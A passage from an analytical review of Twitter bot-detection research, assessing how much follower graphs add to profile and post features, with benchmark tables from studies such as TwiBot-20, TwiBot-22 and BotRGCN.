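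With a random forest, all the features together gave an MCC of 0.987 and an accuracy of 0.994, compared with 0.967 and 0.987 for profile features alone. The extra data reduced the errors from about 51 to about 23, which is worthwhile, but that data included posts as well as lists. The benefit also depended on the algorithm. A support vector machine, which separates the classes with a boundary as far as possible from both, improved in accuracy from 0.961 to 0.987, while a Bayesian network got slightly worse, from 0.966 to 0.960.

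This dataset probably favours profile features. About three-quarters of the humans came from a group in which sociologists had discarded every account without a biography or a profile picture, so the selection partly determined how the human profiles looked. The researchers also tried the profile classifier on harder accounts: 1,500 randomly chosen followers of Barack Obama, whom they assumed to be human, and 1,401 purchased fakes left over from the original order. The random forest's accuracy fell to 0.929, and it flagged about 170 of Obama's followers, some of whom may actually have been fake. Follow lists could have improved accuracy more here than on the original set, but Cresci and colleagues did not test them.

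The overlap would shrink if fake followers had more followers of their own. Cresci and colleagues argue that the link ratio is harder to evade than simple profile features, and buying one-way followers would raise an account's follower count without raising its link ratio. But at 2013 prices, bringing a fake from 18 followers to the human average of 916 would have cost $12 to $17, about 900 times the price of the fake. Making the fakes follow each other would be much cheaper, but it would also raise the link ratio.

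Follower and following lists can add more for accounts that already have many followers. *On Profiling Bots in Social Media* found that bots in Singapore in 2014 had fewer mutual links than humans, and that broadcast bots, the most popular kind, had the fewest. It measured this by dividing the number of mutual links by the number of accounts linked to the ego in either direction. An account that follows 100 others and has 100,000 followers can't score above 0.001, even if all 100 follow it back. A low score may therefore reflect popularity, which is already in the profile. The same account's bidirectional link ratio could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so for popular accounts it adds information that the counts don't.

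### Summarising the neighbours' profiles

A program can also summarise the profiles of the accounts a user follows, without looking at the links among those accounts. Researchers call these summaries friendship-preference features because they describe the kind of account the user chooses to follow. The neighbour-based features of Yang, Harkreader and Gu are early examples. These features are easier to fake than the bidirectional link ratio, because a bot can match a real person's values by copying that person's follow list.

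Different kinds of bot can also have opposite values of the same feature. Yang, Harkreader and Gu expected spammers to follow accounts with few tweets. Cresci and colleagues found that fake followers followed accounts with more tweets than the accounts humans followed, perhaps because people who buy followers want publicity and post a lot. A classifier trained on spammers could therefore treat following accounts with many tweets as evidence that an account is human, even though it is a sign of a fake follower.

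In the experiments on fake followers, neighbours' profiles did not make up for the loss of the link ratio. The researchers simplified the nine-feature tree to 11 nodes, leaving only the link ratio, account age and two summaries of the neighbours' follower counts. It was still 98.2 per cent accurate. When they removed the link ratio and simplified the tree in the same way, accuracy fell to 93.3 per cent, although account age and both summaries were still available.

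Varol and colleagues summarised the profiles of a different set of neighbours, the accounts that the ego retweeted or mentioned, or that retweeted or mentioned the ego. The features included those accounts' ages, follower counts and languages, and the share that still had the default profile picture. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each of six classes of features. Profile features did best, and content features also achieved an AUC above 0.9. The other four classes, including neighbours' profiles and the structure of the interaction network, each exceeded 0.8.

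However, the overall figures suggest that the six classes of features contain much of the same information. All 1,150 features together had an AUC of 0.95, and the ten best were enough to reach 0.9. If Varol and colleagues used the same accounts for all these tests, the other five classes together added less than 0.05 to the AUC of profile features alone.

### Adding followers' conversations

Beskow and Carley, in *You Are Known by Your Friends*, trained a classifier at each of their three levels of data collection, keeping the earlier features each time. In ten-fold cross-validation, performance improved at both steps:

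| Data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile and one post | 0.796 | 0.868 | 0.697 | 0.868 |
| Plus the account's timeline | 0.834 | 0.897 | 0.752 | 0.918 |
| Plus the followers' timelines | 0.858 | 0.904 | 0.798 | 0.941 |

Adding the account's own timeline raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. Adding the followers' timelines raised it by another 2.4 points, but collecting them took hours instead of minutes. Both improvements were statistically significant.

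The third classifier's network consisted of retweets, mentions and replies, and the program used follow links only to choose whose posts to collect. Beskow and Carley started from followers instead of followed accounts because an operator has less control over followers, and fewer of them are celebrities or news outlets. They left follow links out of the graph because operators can simulate them with networks of bots, and because linking every follower to the account being classified would have joined separate conversations into one piece. They wanted to see how fragmented the network was, because bots' followers seemed to be only loosely connected to each other.

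Beskow and Carley used this network to compute density, reciprocity, clustering, the number of separate pieces and counts of three-account patterns. But the third classifier also gained many features unrelated to network structure, including the followers' average age, the similarity of their wording, and the share of them that post around the clock. Beskow and Carley found that several kinds of feature helped, but did not test the network measures separately. The 2.4-point gain therefore reflects all the added information about an account's followers, and the share that comes from network structure is unknown.

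They also tested the classifiers on 337 bots and 337 humans that they had labelled by hand. To find the bots, they started with suspicious accounts in discussions of the Swedish election, Russian propaganda and the Middle East, then searched those accounts' followers and the followers' followers. Four training sets were available for all three classifiers. One came from Debot, a detector that looks for accounts posting at the same times, and two came from Cresci and colleagues. The fourth consisted of accounts whose names were random strings of 15 characters. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by F1.

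| Training data | Profile and one post | Plus the account's timeline | Plus the followers' timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debot | 0.527, 0.490 | 0.675, 0.687 | 0.674, 0.599 |
| Cresci, 2015 | 0.404, 0.559 | 0.596, 0.426 | 0.541, 0.231 |
| Cresci, 2017 | 0.419, 0.576 | 0.600, 0.451 | 0.507, 0.120 |
| Random names | 0.572, 0.291 | 0.550, 0.286 | 0.533, 0.236 |

With all four training sets, adding the followers' timelines reduced F1 and did not improve accuracy, so the improvement seen in cross-validation did not carry over to this test. Labelling every account a bot would give an F1 of about 0.67 on this test, and only one of the 12 classifiers did better.

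With the Debot training data, adding network features changed the type of error but barely affected the number of errors. Wrongly flagged humans fell from 104 to 31, but the classifier found only 159 bots instead of 233. This might suit a platform that wants to avoid suspending real people. The change may be partly due to the threshold of 0.5 used for every classifier. If the third classifier gave lower scores to all the new accounts, a lower threshold could have found more bots. The AUCs in the paper can't show whether this is the case, because they match values calculated from yes/no predictions instead of scores.

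The comparison between the first classifier and the other two is less reliable because they classified slightly different sets of accounts. The published counts add up to 673 accounts for the first and 653 for the others.

The choice of training data mattered more than the followers' timelines did. The highest accuracy in the test, 0.713, came from a classifier that used only profiles and single posts but was trained on accounts Twitter had suspended. *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection Through Data Selection* (2020) takes this approach further. Its framework uses so little profile data that it can process all public tweets in real time, and it selects training datasets carefully to improve results on accounts from other sources.

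The followers' timelines were still of some use. With the Debot training data, the third classifier found 32 bots that both of the others had missed. That supports using this resource-intensive data as a second check, though doing so adds some false alarms.

### Links to known bots

Network data can be more useful once investigators have found a few bots, because they can then look for accounts connected to them. *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016) describes a four-week competition that the US defence research agency DARPA held in early 2015. Six teams searched for 39 bots among 7,038 accounts in a simulated copy of Twitter. The bots had taken part in an earlier contest to influence anti-vaccine activists. Teams had about 4.1 million tweets and weekly snapshots of follow links. They gained a point for each correct guess and lost a quarter of a point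 for each wrong one.

Five teams found all 39 bots, and the sixth found 38. The University of Southern California made no wrong guesses. Sentimetrix, the winning company, made one but finished six days earlier. Bots made up just over 0.5% of the accounts, a much more realistic share than in the balanced datasets of other studies.

Teams found their first bots mostly by inspecting suspicious accounts for signs such as stock photographs, very long posting sessions and odd grammar. Sentimetrix identified four bots this way, found 25 more by analysing the network and grouping similar accounts, and then trained a classifier that found the last ten. The Southern California team also began with four and found the next 21 by combining links to known bots with posts, sentiment and clustering.

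One of the network features was the number of known bots that an account followed. If an account followed 100 others at random in this dataset, it would follow 0.06 of the first four bots on average, so following even two would be very unusual. But people don't choose at random, and someone active in the vaccine debate would be more likely to follow several of the bots. The number is therefore better for choosing accounts to inspect than for proving that they are bots.

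Follow links help identify bots because bots often follow one another to raise their follower counts. Varol and colleagues collected 46 billion follow links and found that accounts with high bot scores mostly followed, and were followed by, other high-scoring accounts, while accounts with human-like scores mostly followed each other. An operator can avoid this kind of detection by stopping its bots from following one another, but would then have to get followers some other way.

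The competition doesn't show how much the follow links contributed, because no team reported its results without them. The conditions were also unusually favourable. The organisers confirmed or rejected every guess immediately, so teams could use each confirmed bot to find others. The Indiana University team saw two distinct types of bot, which Subrahmanian and colleagues attribute to two groups of designers, so several of the bots probably ran on the same software. Accounts that share software can be easy to group by their posts and profiles alone. No team found existing methods of Sybil detection useful.

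The weekly snapshots also let teams measure how often an account unfollowed others. This could be a strong signal, because some bots follow people, wait for them to follow back and then unfollow them, but it is hard to collect outside the simulation. Cresci and colleagues left a similar rule out of their tests because Twitter provided only current lists with no dates, so detecting an unfollow meant fetching the same lists repeatedly. Counting the known bots that an account follows takes much less work because it requires only a single list.

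## Benchmarks that supply the follower graph with the labels

To measure how much follow links add to profiles and posts in detecting bots, researchers need all three for the same labelled accounts, and few datasets have them. In 2022 the Bot Repository, a public collection of data for bot research, listed 18 datasets, but only two included a follow graph. These were Cresci-15, which contains the fake followers that Cresci and colleagues bought, and TwiBot-20. The much larger TwiBot-22 appeared the same year. Researchers who use these benchmarks don't have to collect follow links themselves, but the two TwiBot sets contain only a small fraction of the links that their accounts had on Twitter.

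### Building TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22

In *TwiBot-20*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) started from 40 seed accounts in politics, business, entertainment and sports. Some were famous, such as @SpeakerPelosi and @amazon, and others belonged to people who commented on related posts. From each seed, a program traced follow links in both directions, stopping at the third layer. Between July and September 2020, it collected about 229,600 accounts and up to 200 posts from each. Only 11,826 of the accounts have labels.

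The TwiBot-20 paper reports 455,958 follow links. *RF-GNN* (Shi, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) reports 227,979 for the same dataset, exactly half, so the larger figure probably counts every link twice. The lower figure is about one link per account. The TwiBot-20 paper mentions no limit on how many neighbours the program kept, but there must have been one, because in 2012 the two-step graph of a single user who followed 100 accounts typically held more accounts than the whole of TwiBot-20.

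Feng, Tan and colleagues grew the TwiBot-22 graph in January 2022 from a single seed, the account of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The appendices of *TwiBot-22* (2022) describe the procedure. For each account it expanded, the program fetched 1,000 followers and 1,000 followed accounts, and kept six. To choose the six, it picked one profile attribute, such as follower count or account age, and applied one of two rules. The first took neighbours from the top, middle and bottom of the attribute's range. The second favoured neighbours whose value was far from that of the account being expanded.

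| | TwiBot-20 | TwiBot-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed accounts | 40 | 1 |
| Accounts | 229,580 | 1,000,000 |
| Labelled accounts | 11,826 | 1,000,000 |
| Bots among the labelled accounts | 56% | 14% |
| Follow links | 227,979 | 3,743,634 |
| Follow links per account | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Neighbours kept per expanded account | Not stated | 6 |

Nearly all of TwiBot-22's 170 million links connect accounts to their posts or posts to hashtags. About 3.7 million are follow links between accounts. This total adds 2,626,979 "following" links to 1,116,655 "follower" links, and some links may appear in both groups.

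Neither dataset can give the true size, density or duplication of a two-step graph. Suppose an ego and its six neighbours each keep six neighbours. The graph then has at most 43 accounts, whether the full one had 5,000 or 500,000. With 43 accounts and no other links, its density is 1/43, or about 0.02, which is set entirely by the collection rule. Duplication is just as unreliable, because two accounts may follow hundreds of the same people, none of whom appear in the dataset. The profiles still show how many accounts each user followed, which gives the size of the first step, but the data don't show how much the second-step lists overlapped.

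Researchers could use the account identifiers to fetch complete lists. At X's 2026 prices, two-step graphs for TwiBot-20's labelled accounts would cost about $24 million if each labelled account followed 400 others and each of those had a list of 500 names. The graphs would also describe today's network, from which many of the old bots have presumably disappeared.

### One round of a graph neural network

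Most detectors designed for these benchmarks are graph neural networks. Such a network starts with a set of numbers for every account, usually computed from its profile and posts. In each round, it replaces an account's numbers with a combination of its own and its neighbours' numbers. In the notation that Shi and colleagues use, slightly simplified, a round is:

new values of v = COMBINE(old values of v, AGGREGATE(old values of v's neighbours))

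Suppose that E is linked to A and B, which aren't linked to each other. Each account has two values. The first is 1 if the account still has the default profile picture and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the share of its posts that contain links. A very simple network could work like this:

1. Each account sends its two values to its neighbours.
2. Each account averages the values it receives.
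3. Each account takes the midpoint between its own values and that average.
4. A classifier averages the two resulting values to get a bot score.

| Account | Own values | Average of neighbours | Values after one round | Score without the graph | Score with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0, 0.2 | 1, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.475 |
| A | 1, 0.8 | 0, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.500 |
| B | 1, 0.6 | 0, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.450 |

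E's score rises from 0.10 to 0.475 because its neighbours have default pictures and post many links. If A and B had the same values as E, E's score would stay at 0.10, even with the same follow links. If all the accounts in a graph had identical profiles and posts, this network would give them all the same score however they were connected, because the follow links only determine whose profile and post information reaches each account.

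E's values after the first round also don't depend on whether its neighbours follow each other. A link between A and B would change their values in that round, but not E's. A second round would pass the change on to E, raising its score from 0.475 to 0.569. Two rounds therefore use information from two steps away, but they don't measure density or duplication directly.

Real graph neural networks use hundreds of values per account and learn from labelled examples how to weight them. A graph convolutional network (GCN) weights an account's neighbours by a fixed rule, while a graph attention network (GAT) learns which neighbours to give more weight. BotRGCN, a detector from 2021, treats different kinds of link separately and uses a language model to process posts and descriptions. A model that adds up the neighbours' values instead of averaging them can also capture how many neighbours an account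 has. But a high score from any of these models may depend more on the neighbours' profiles than on the shape of the follower graph.

### Thirty-five detectors on shared data

Feng and colleagues re-implemented 35 detectors and ran each five times on nine datasets, including both TwiBot sets. The table gives the best and worst average accuracy in each group. Several detectors could not handle the size of TwiBot-22, so the TwiBot-22 columns cover fewer detectors.

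| Data used | TwiBot-20, best | TwiBot-20, worst | TwiBot-22, best | TwiBot-22, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account features | 0.816 | 0.591 | 0.765 | 0.659 |
| Text | 0.755 | 0.478 | 0.721 | 0.702 |
| Features and text | 0.840 | 0.587 | 0.764 | 0.304 |
| Graph, with features or text or both | 0.869 | 0.513 | 0.797 | 0.477 |

The best detector on each TwiBot set used the graph, and the researchers conclude that graph-based methods are generally more effective. But the lead was small. The best graph method beat Bot-Detective, which uses only features and text, by 2.9 percentage points on TwiBot-20, and beat the best method without a graph by 3.2 points on TwiBot-22. Except for the text-based detectors on TwiBot-22, detectors that use the same kind of data differed from each other by far more than that, so the choice of detector generally mattered more than the kind of data it used.

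The ranking also depends on the measure and the dataset. On TwiBot-22, Kantepe and Ganiz's detector, which uses no graph, had the highest F1, at 0.587. BotRGCN scored 0.575, although a gap of that size is within the variation between runs. On Cresci-15, the most accurate detector was LOBO, which also uses no graph, at 0.984, while the best graph neural network reached 0.972.

No detector reached 80 per cent accuracy on TwiBot-22, where 86 per cent of the accounts are human. The share of humans among the test accounts was probably lower, at about 71 per cent, because NameBot, which uses only usernames, was 70.6 per cent accurate despite finding almost no bots (F1 0.005). The paper describes a random split, which doesn't explain the difference. A program that always answered "human" would have beaten every detector if the test accounts had the same mix as the full dataset, but with the estimated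 mix it would be about 71 per cent accurate. BotRGCN's 79.7 per cent is a real improvement on that, but many of the other detectors were barely more accurate than such a program.

Two detectors that classify an account from its ego graph, the network immediately around it, did poorly on TwiBot-20. GraphHist scored 0.513, while always answering "bot" would score about 0.56. FriendBot, a version of the method Beskow and Carley developed from followers' conversations, scored 0.759. Neither could handle TwiBot-22. These results are weak evidence against ego-graph measures in general, because the data include few of each account's neighbours.

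*Exploring social bots* (2024) later supported the case for simpler data. Lopez-Joya, Diaz-Garcia and colleagues gathered features from earlier papers, added new ones and selected the most useful for a random forest and other standard algorithms. They tested these classifiers on Cresci-15, Cresci-17 and TwiBot-20, and report beating the state of the art on several measures. They left out graph features, partly because many datasets have no network data and partly because large networks take a long time to process. Their features do include follower counts and the ratio of followers to followed accounts, so the system had all the information about an account's connections that its profile provides.

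### Removing the graph from the same detector

Rankings compare detectors that differ in many ways. A graph-based detector may lead because it has a better language model or a more suitable algorithm, rather than because it uses follow links. Feng and colleagues therefore removed what they regarded as the graph part from six detectors and tested them again, which gives much better evidence of what the graph adds. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the full detector and the second is for the version without the graph.

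| Detector | What the researchers removed | Accuracy, TwiBot-20 | Accuracy, TwiBot-22 | F1, TwiBot-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGT | Graph layers | 0.866, 0.826 | 0.765, 0.754 | 0.429, 0.412 |
| BotRGCN | Graph layers | 0.857, 0.826 | 0.797, 0.754 | 0.575, 0.412 |
| Knauth | Follower and followed counts | 0.819, 0.814 | 0.713, 0.715 | 0.371, 0.113 |
| Moghaddam and Abbaspour | 11 features of neighbours | 0.740, 0.722 | 0.738, 0.733 | 0.321, 0.320 |
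| EvolveBot | 4 features of neighbours | 0.658, 0.651 | 0.711, 0.710 | 0.141, 0.140 |
| Alhosseini and colleagues | Graph layers | 0.599, 0.618 | 0.707, 0.669 | 0.057, 0.035 |

BotRGCN and RGT (Relational Graph Transformers) show the graph's effect most clearly. Without their graph layers, both become the same ordinary neural network with the same account features, so their scores without the graph match. Adding the graph raised accuracy by 3.1 to 4.0 points on TwiBot-20 and by 1.1 to 4.3 points on TwiBot-22.

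BotRGCN's improvement on TwiBot-22 is more useful than 4.3 points might suggest. The share of test accounts that were correctly identified bots can be calculated from accuracy and F1, because F1 equals twice that share divided by the sum of twice that share and the share of errors. This share is 8.6 per cent without the graph and 13.7 per cent with it. If 29 per cent of the test accounts were bots, BotRGCN found about 47 per cent of them with the graph and 29 per cent without. Its precision also rose, from about 0.69 to 0.75.

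The other four rows give much less evidence about the follow graph. For Knauth's detector, the researchers removed only the follower and followed counts, which come with the profile. Its F1 on TwiBot-22 fell from 0.371 to 0.113, but the test used no follow lists. EvolveBot uses the features that Yang, Harkreader and Gu designed to be hard to fake, and removing four neighbour-based ones made almost no difference. Those four describe a spammer's neighbourhood, most of which is missing from both datasets. The figures for the last detector are hard to trust, because the paper's main comparison lists its accuracy on TwiBot-22 as 0.477 instead of 0.707.

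The comparison also includes the GCN, the GAT, SimpleHGN and HGT (Heterogeneous Graph Transformer), which start from the same account features as BotRGCN. Readers can therefore compare their scores with that of the version without a graph, although their designs differ in more than their use of links.

| Network | Accuracy, TwiBot-20 | Difference from no graph, in points | Accuracy, TwiBot-22 | Difference from no graph, in points |
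|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 0.826 | | 0.754 | |
| GCN | 0.775 | −5.1 | 0.784 | +3.0 |
| GAT | 0.833 | +0.7 | 0.795 | +4.1 |
| SimpleHGN | 0.867 | +4.1 | 0.767 | +1.3 |
| HGT | 0.869 | +4.3 | 0.749 | −0.5 |

The graph made the GCN worse on TwiBot-20 and HGT slightly worse on TwiBot-22. HGT was the most accurate of all 35 detectors on TwiBot-20, so a good result on one benchmark is a poor predictor of results on the other. Of the networks with these features, only BotRGCN gained at least three points on both benchmarks.

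The removal test has three limitations. First, the graph layers bring in the neighbours' profiles and posts along with the links. To separate the effect of the links from that of the neighbours' features, researchers could keep every account's features but shuffle the links, or keep the links and give every account the same features. Second, TwiBot-22's labels came partly from graph neural networks, including one of the same type as BotRGCN, which may favour graph-based detectors. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the gain was similar on TwiBot-20, whose labels did not come from such networks. Third, the test used only about one to four links per account. A full graph might add more, or its thousands of uninformative links might obscure the useful ones.

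With so few links, expanding an account as in TwiBot-22 would cost about $26 at X's 2026 prices: up to $20 for the 2,000 names and $6 for 200 posts from each of the six chosen neighbours. A full two-step graph can easily cost $2,000. If a few neighbours are enough to gain three or four points, the full graph is worth the extra money only if it gains more, and neither benchmark can show whether it does.

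### Links without features, and graphs with few links

Shi and colleagues tested how well links alone identify automated accounts. They built graphs from only the labelled accounts, then trained on a tenth of these accounts and tested on eight-tenths. Node2vec, the random-walk method that Karpov and Glazkova applied to VKontakte, used only the links. The random forest used only the accounts' features, and the GCN used both.

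| | Cresci-15 | TwiBot-20 | MGTAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 5,301 | 11,826 | 10,199 |
| Links | 14,220 | 15,434 | 1,700,108 |
| Accuracy, node2vec | 0.732 | 0.519 | 0.734 |
| Accuracy, random forest | 0.944 | 0.734 | 0.845 |
| Accuracy, GCN | 0.952 | 0.678 | 0.850 |

On TwiBot-20, classifying accounts by links alone worked worse than labelling every account a bot. On Cresci-15, it worked better than always choosing the more common label, which would be right 63 per cent of the time, but far worse than using the features. The GCN scored only slightly higher than the random forest on Cresci-15 and MGTAB, and 5.7 points lower on TwiBot-20.

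The GCN's advantage was only half a point on MGTAB, which has 167 links per account, of seven kinds. A shortage of links therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the result on TwiBot-20, where each labelled account has an average of only 1.3 links to other labelled accounts. More links don't help much if they carry little information or if the GCN combines them badly.

*Comparative Analysis of Graph-Based Methods for Detecting Coordinated Cryptocurrency Scam Networks* (Ogogo, 2026), a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, looked at sparseness more directly. It compared nine combinations of methods on the same sample of 5,000 TwiBot-22 accounts, using five-fold cross-validation. The sample contained just 313 follow links, and about 94 per cent of the accounts followed nobody else in it. Random sampling removes most of a graph's links because a link remains only if both of its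 accounts are sampled. A sample of 1 account in 200 keeps about 1 link in 40,000, or about 94 of TwiBot-22's 3.7 million.

Ogogo's main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for bots and humans. Bots made up 7.5 per cent of the sample, so labelling every account human gives a macro-F1 of 0.480.

| Method | Macro-F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest on post features, no graph | 0.501 | 0.691 |
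| Simplified GCN on the same features | 0.503 | 0.678 |
| Communities plus post features | 0.488 | 0.685 |
| Node2vec plus post features | 0.480 | 0.649 |
| Node2vec alone, with logistic regression | 0.480 | 0.511 |
| Post features plus graph measures and communities | 0.491 | 0.691 |

On the real graph, none of the methods did much better than always answering "human", and adding graph information to the post features did not improve the AUC. The thesis captions the full table as results for a synthetic graph, but its discussion makes clear that they come from the real one.

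To test whether sparseness was the problem, Ogogo generated an artificial graph of 5,000 accounts with 18,065 links. The simplified GCN then reached a macro-F1 of 0.945, while the random forest without the graph fell to 0.460. Ogogo concludes that graph methods work once a graph is dense enough, and that how researchers sample accounts matters more than which algorithm they choose.

The experiment doesn't isolate density, however, because Ogogo also decided whom the artificial accounts would follow. Bots and humans each sent 65 per cent of their links to accounts of their own class. The artificial post features were almost useless, since always answering "human" would have scored 0.462. The only good source of information was the graph, which Ogogo had designed to be informative. The artificial graph has 3.6 links per account, almost the same as the whole of TwiBot-22, where the graph layers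 improved BotRGCN's accuracy by 4.3 points. Real links are evidently much less informative than the artificial ones.

A smaller test in the thesis supports the same conclusion. Ogogo ran node2vec and a GCN on 751 connected TwiBot-22 accounts, whose graph was about twice as dense as the artificial one, and neither method found any bots. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a smaller graph is denser for the same number of links per account, and this one had only about one link per account. But it does show that density is a poor way to judge whether a graph has enough links to be useful.

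The thesis is most convincing on sampling. Accounts chosen at random usually have too few links among them to test anything. Collecting the neighbours of each chosen account avoids this problem but takes more work per account.

### Bots that link mainly to humans

Averaging over neighbours works best when linked accounts tend to belong to the same class, a pattern called homophily. If E in the three-account example is a bot disguised by a normal profile, its suspicious neighbours help to expose it. Averaging works poorly under the opposite pattern, heterophily. Suppose instead that E is a person and that A and B are bots that have followed E to look normal. Their own features give A and B scores of 0.90 and 0.80, well above E's 0.10. After one round of averaging, all three scores lie between 0.45 and 0.50, and B's is lower than E's, so B looks more human than E.

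A bot can easily create links between unlike accounts, or heterophily, on Twitter because it can follow people without their consent. He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery*, call this tactic interaction camouflage. They note that networks designed for homophily can do worse on such graphs than models that ignore links. Heterophily may therefore explain why the GCN scored below methods without a graph on TwiBot-20, though the published scores don't prove it. Sampling can also increase heterophily. When adding an account's neighbours, one of TwiBot-22's two sampling rules favoured those unlike the account, so the dataset's links may connect dissimilar accounts more often than Twitter's links did.

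Their system, BotHP, handles heterophily by processing every account with two networks. One is an ordinary graph neural network, which brings out what an account has in common with its neighbours. The other is a small neural network that uses only the account's own features. In the example, the second network would preserve the original scores of 0.10, 0.90 and 0.80, so the classifier could use them alongside the averaged ones.

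BotHP first trains without labels. It hides the features of some accounts, and its graph part learns to reconstruct them from the accounts' neighbours. Its other part learns to reconstruct each account's features from an incomplete version of them. To handle bots that belong together but have no links to each other, BotHP also learns a set of prototypes, each representing a typical kind of account. It makes its internal representations of accounts of the same kind more alike, wherever those accounts are in the network. It then learns from labelled bots and humans.

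He and colleagues report that BotHP consistently improved existing graph-based detectors on two benchmarks and reduced their need for labelled data. These results support the design, but they don't show that the graph caused the improvement. Half of BotHP is a model that doesn't use links, and the prototypes find similar accounts without using links between them. If averaging had hidden useful profile features, restoring them could raise the score even if the links contributed nothing. The fairest comparison is with a strong model that has the same features and no graph.

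The scores published with *MGTAB* allow a rough version of that comparison for older networks. Using features alone, a support vector machine scored 88.7 out of 100 and logistic regression 88.5. The GCN scored 85.8, SimpleHGN 91.4 and RGT 92.1. As on TwiBot-20, the simple GCN did worse than methods without a graph, while networks that treat links more selectively gained three or four points. The MGTAB graph includes several kinds of link besides follows, so the gain can't be attributed to follows alone.

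### A graph without follow links

If much of the benefit comes from comparing accounts with similar ones, a detector may not need follow lists. *RoGBot* (Anshul, Rehman and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph neural network that connects accounts by similarity, partly because X restricts access and partly because many datasets have no follower lists.

RoGBot uses the language model BERT to turn each post into a list of numbers, then combines an account's lists into one by taking the highest value in each position. It adds the account's counts of followers, followed accounts, posts and favourites. Accounts with similar combined lists become neighbours in the graph, and a neural network called GraphSAGE passes information between them. Two bots that post in the same style can therefore be neighbours even if they have never interacted.

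The system was 99.8 per cent accurate on Cresci-15, 99.1 per cent on Cresci-17 and 96.8 per cent on PAN 2019, which contains only posts. Cresci-17 and PAN 2019 have no follow links, so a graph-based detector can be very accurate without them. But accuracy on the Cresci sets was already high. LOBO had reached 98.4 per cent on Cresci-15 without a graph, and Bot-Detective had reached 98.4 per cent on Cresci-17. TwiBot-20, where the graph layers of BotRGCN and RGT added three to four points, would be a harder and more informative test.

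A similarity graph also contains no new information about an account's place in the network. RoGBot computes it from the same posts and counts that an ordinary classifier could use, so any gain comes from comparing accounts. A bot can evade this comparison by posting less uniformly, though not by following real people. A follow graph is at least a separate source of evidence. To measure its value, researchers could run the same model on TwiBot-20 with follow links, with similarity links and with no links, using identical account features each time. If similarity links worked as well as follow links, there would be little reason to pay for follower lists.

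## Whether the results carry over to new accounts and better labels

A high score in cross-validation shows that a set of features separates bots from humans in one dataset. The difference may come from automation or from how researchers found the two groups. If they bought the bots and recruited the humans through a survey, a classifier can score well by distinguishing purchased accounts from survey participants. This problem affects profile, content and network features. A dataset can therefore make the follow graph look informative when it isn't, or make profile features score so well that adding the graph can't improve the result.

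### How little some datasets require

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, tested how much of the published accuracy depends on sophisticated methods. They trained decision trees on 11 public Twitter datasets, limiting each tree to at most four questions per account. On nine of the ten datasets with a published accuracy for comparison, the trees' accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best detector's.

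They then trained random forests on nine of ten datasets and tested them on the one left out. The last column gives the balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

| Dataset | Questions in a row | Accuracy of the small tree | Best published accuracy | Balanced accuracy when left out of training |
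|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Feedback-2019 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| RTbust-2019 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Midterm-2018 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Stock-2018 | 3 | 0.80 | None found | 0.56 |
| Cresci-17 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Gilani-2017 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Cresci-15 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Yang-2013 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Caverlee-2011 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.57 |

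Some of the questions have nothing to do with automation. One tree for Cresci-17 only checked whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake". The human accounts in that dataset came from an earlier project on natural disasters, which had contacted people who tweeted about earthquakes. For Caverlee-2011, an important question was when the account was created, because the researchers had collected spammers over about eight months, and few of those accounts were more than a month old when collection began.

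On TwiBot-20, checking only whether Twitter had verified an account gives almost the same accuracy as BotRGCN without its graph layers, which scored 82.6 per cent. Feng and colleagues had labelled every verified account human, and their crawl started from famous users. The three points that the graph layers added may reflect real differences between bots and people. They may also come from identifying accounts connected to verified users, who probably follow each other.

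The three highest scores in the last column belong to datasets that share accounts or collection methods with others. Most of the rest are close to 0.5. When Hays and colleagues trained forests on one dataset and tested them on another, the forests usually did no better than guessing and sometimes did worse. The researchers suggest that a score could fall below 0.5 if the bots are the active accounts in one dataset and the quiet ones in the other.

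These forests used only the numbers of followers, followed accounts, posts, and lists that include the account. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that profile counts carry over badly, but it did not test the posts themselves or follow lists.

Profile and content features can carry over much better when the labels come from one source. In *Classification of Twitter Accounts into Automated Agents and Human Users*, Gilani, Kochmar and Crowcroft (2017) had four annotators label 3,536 accounts in four popularity bands, from about 1,000 followers to over 9 million. A random forest trained on three bands was 82 to 90 per cent accurate on the fourth, compared with 86 to 100 per cent when trained on all four. The bands differed considerably, with automated accounts older than human ones in the most popular band but younger among accounts with about 1,000 followers. The features differed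 from those in the previous experiment, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the failure to carry over between datasets comes from how researchers collect and label accounts.

### How researchers label accounts

Most labels come from people looking at profiles. In the study by Gilani and colleagues, individual annotators agreed with the majority label 96 per cent of the time for the most popular accounts, but only 81 per cent for accounts with around 100,000 followers. Some of these less popular accounts seemed to have been automated before a person took them over, and others seemed to have been run by a person before they were automated. The researchers dropped accounts when the annotators split two against two.

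The choice of accounts also affects how hard they are to label. Varol and colleagues drew 300 accounts from each tenth of their first classifier's score range, so borderline accounts were probably much more common in their set than on Twitter. Cornelissen and colleagues tested the two-step graph on the same accounts, which may partly explain their modest results.

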